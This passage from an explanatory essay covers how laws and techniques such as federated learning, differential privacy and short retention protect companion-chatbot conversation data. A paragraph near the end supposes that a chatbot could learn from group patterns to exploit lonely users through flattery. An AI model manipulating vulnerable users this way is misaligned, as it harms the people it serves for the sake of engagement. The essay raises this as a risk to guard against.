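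State laws on companion chatbots mostly regulate the conversation rather than what companies do with the record of it. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users they are talking to an AI if they might think otherwise, to have a procedure for suicidal users, and to remind known minors every three hours to take a break. New York has similar rules on disclosure and suicide. Neither law restricts training on the chats. Further chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states* (2026). In the meantime, states rely on general privacy and consumer law, which lets them act against companies that break their promises to users. A company that clearly announces it will train on all chats breaks no promise by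 doing so.

China has regulated more directly, with rules on human-like AI services that took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 would have barred providers from training on users' conversations without separate consent, and required a guardian's consent for minors' data. Providers would also have had to let users delete their chats and remind them to take a break after two hours. But the draft would also have required providers to detect users' emotional states and dependence so that they could step in, which means closely analyzing private conversations. Rules like these give users privacy from the company but not from the state.

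### Learning with less exposure

Developers can learn a good deal without gathering everyone's conversations in one place, for example by leaving the data on the user's device. Barreto and colleagues' method distinguishes users by a short list of weights, 32 in one version. A phone could learn those weights from its owner's choices without sending the choices anywhere. The developer would still need data from other people to learn the shared features.

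Federated learning extends this to the shared model. Each phone downloads the model, improves it slightly using the phone's own data, and sends back only the changes, which the company averages. Hard, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction*, trained a model for Google's keyboard this way on about 1.5 million phones. The model predicted the next word at least as well as one trained on a server. But it was tiny compared with a leading chatbot, which most phones couldn't train. The changes can also reveal the data used to make them. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, reconstructed images and text from such changes, so a careful developer combines or disguises the changes before anyone can read them.

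Differential privacy limits how much any result can reveal about one person. Adding or removing her data may change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. (Many systems also allow a tiny chance of exceeding this limit.)

The simplest version adds noise before the data leaves the user. Suppose a phone reports its owner's true choice between A and B 75% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. A report of A is then three times as likely from someone who chose A as from someone who chose B, so ε is log 3, or 1.1. If 60% of people prefer A, about 55% of reports will be for A (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25). The lead over an even split has halved, and the company needs four times as many people to detect it. In general, the number of people is multiplied by ((e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1))²:

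| ε | Share of true reports | People needed, compared with no noise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 1.1 times |
| 2 | 88% | 1.7 times |
| 1.1 | 75% | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 62% | 17 times |
| 0.1 | 52% | 400 times |

A big service has enough users to measure average preferences this way, but the method is impractical for rare harms. If a quarter of healthy users falsely report a crisis, they far outnumber the real cases. Detecting the rise from 0.07% to 0.084% would then take about 610 million users per group at an ε of 1.1, compared with 570,000 without the false reports.

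The noise reduces accuracy far less if the company collects the true answers and adds it only to the total. With an ε of 1, the noise typically shifts a count by between one and two people. That is negligible in a test with 400 crises per group, where chance alone typically shifts the count by about 20. This method protects people from anyone who sees the published result, but not from the company, a court or a later buyer, because the original records still exist. For the same reason, it would not have protected Character.AI's users in the sale.

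Adding noise during training reduces a model's quality more visibly. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with an ε of 2. Google found no sign that the model had memorised its training text, but judged it about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. The privacy guarantee applied to each passage of about a thousand tokens (words or parts of words), so someone whose words appeared in many passages had weaker protection.

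Differential privacy also doesn't stop a system from learning about groups. It can hide whether one lonely user was in the data, but if 200,000 lonely users respond to the same kind of flattery, the pattern will still be detectable despite the added noise. A chatbot could then learn to exploit lonely users without remembering anything a particular user said.

Keeping conversations for only a short time is the simplest protection, and it may do surprisingly little harm to predictions of average preferences. Suppose preference data loses half its value in seven years, as Valavi and colleagues found for text, and a company's long archive is as useful as a million fresh comparisons. The latest year of data would then be as useful as about 94,000 fresh comparisons, and the latest month about 8,200. If gains follow the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a company that kept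 one year of data would get 91% of the improvement that the full archive provides, and one that kept a month would get 81%. These figures are rough because nobody has measured how fast preference data ages in chatbots.

Short retention makes slow outcomes harder to study. A company that deletes everything after 30 days can't find out whether people have become more dependent over two years. It can often keep the outcomes without the conversations, for example by storing which version each person used and their answers to a few surveys. But old transcripts are sometimes the only evidence of what a chatbot said to someone who was later harmed, and that person's family may need them in court. A company could delete chats by default and let users choose to keep their own copies, though the conversation a family needs could then already be gone.
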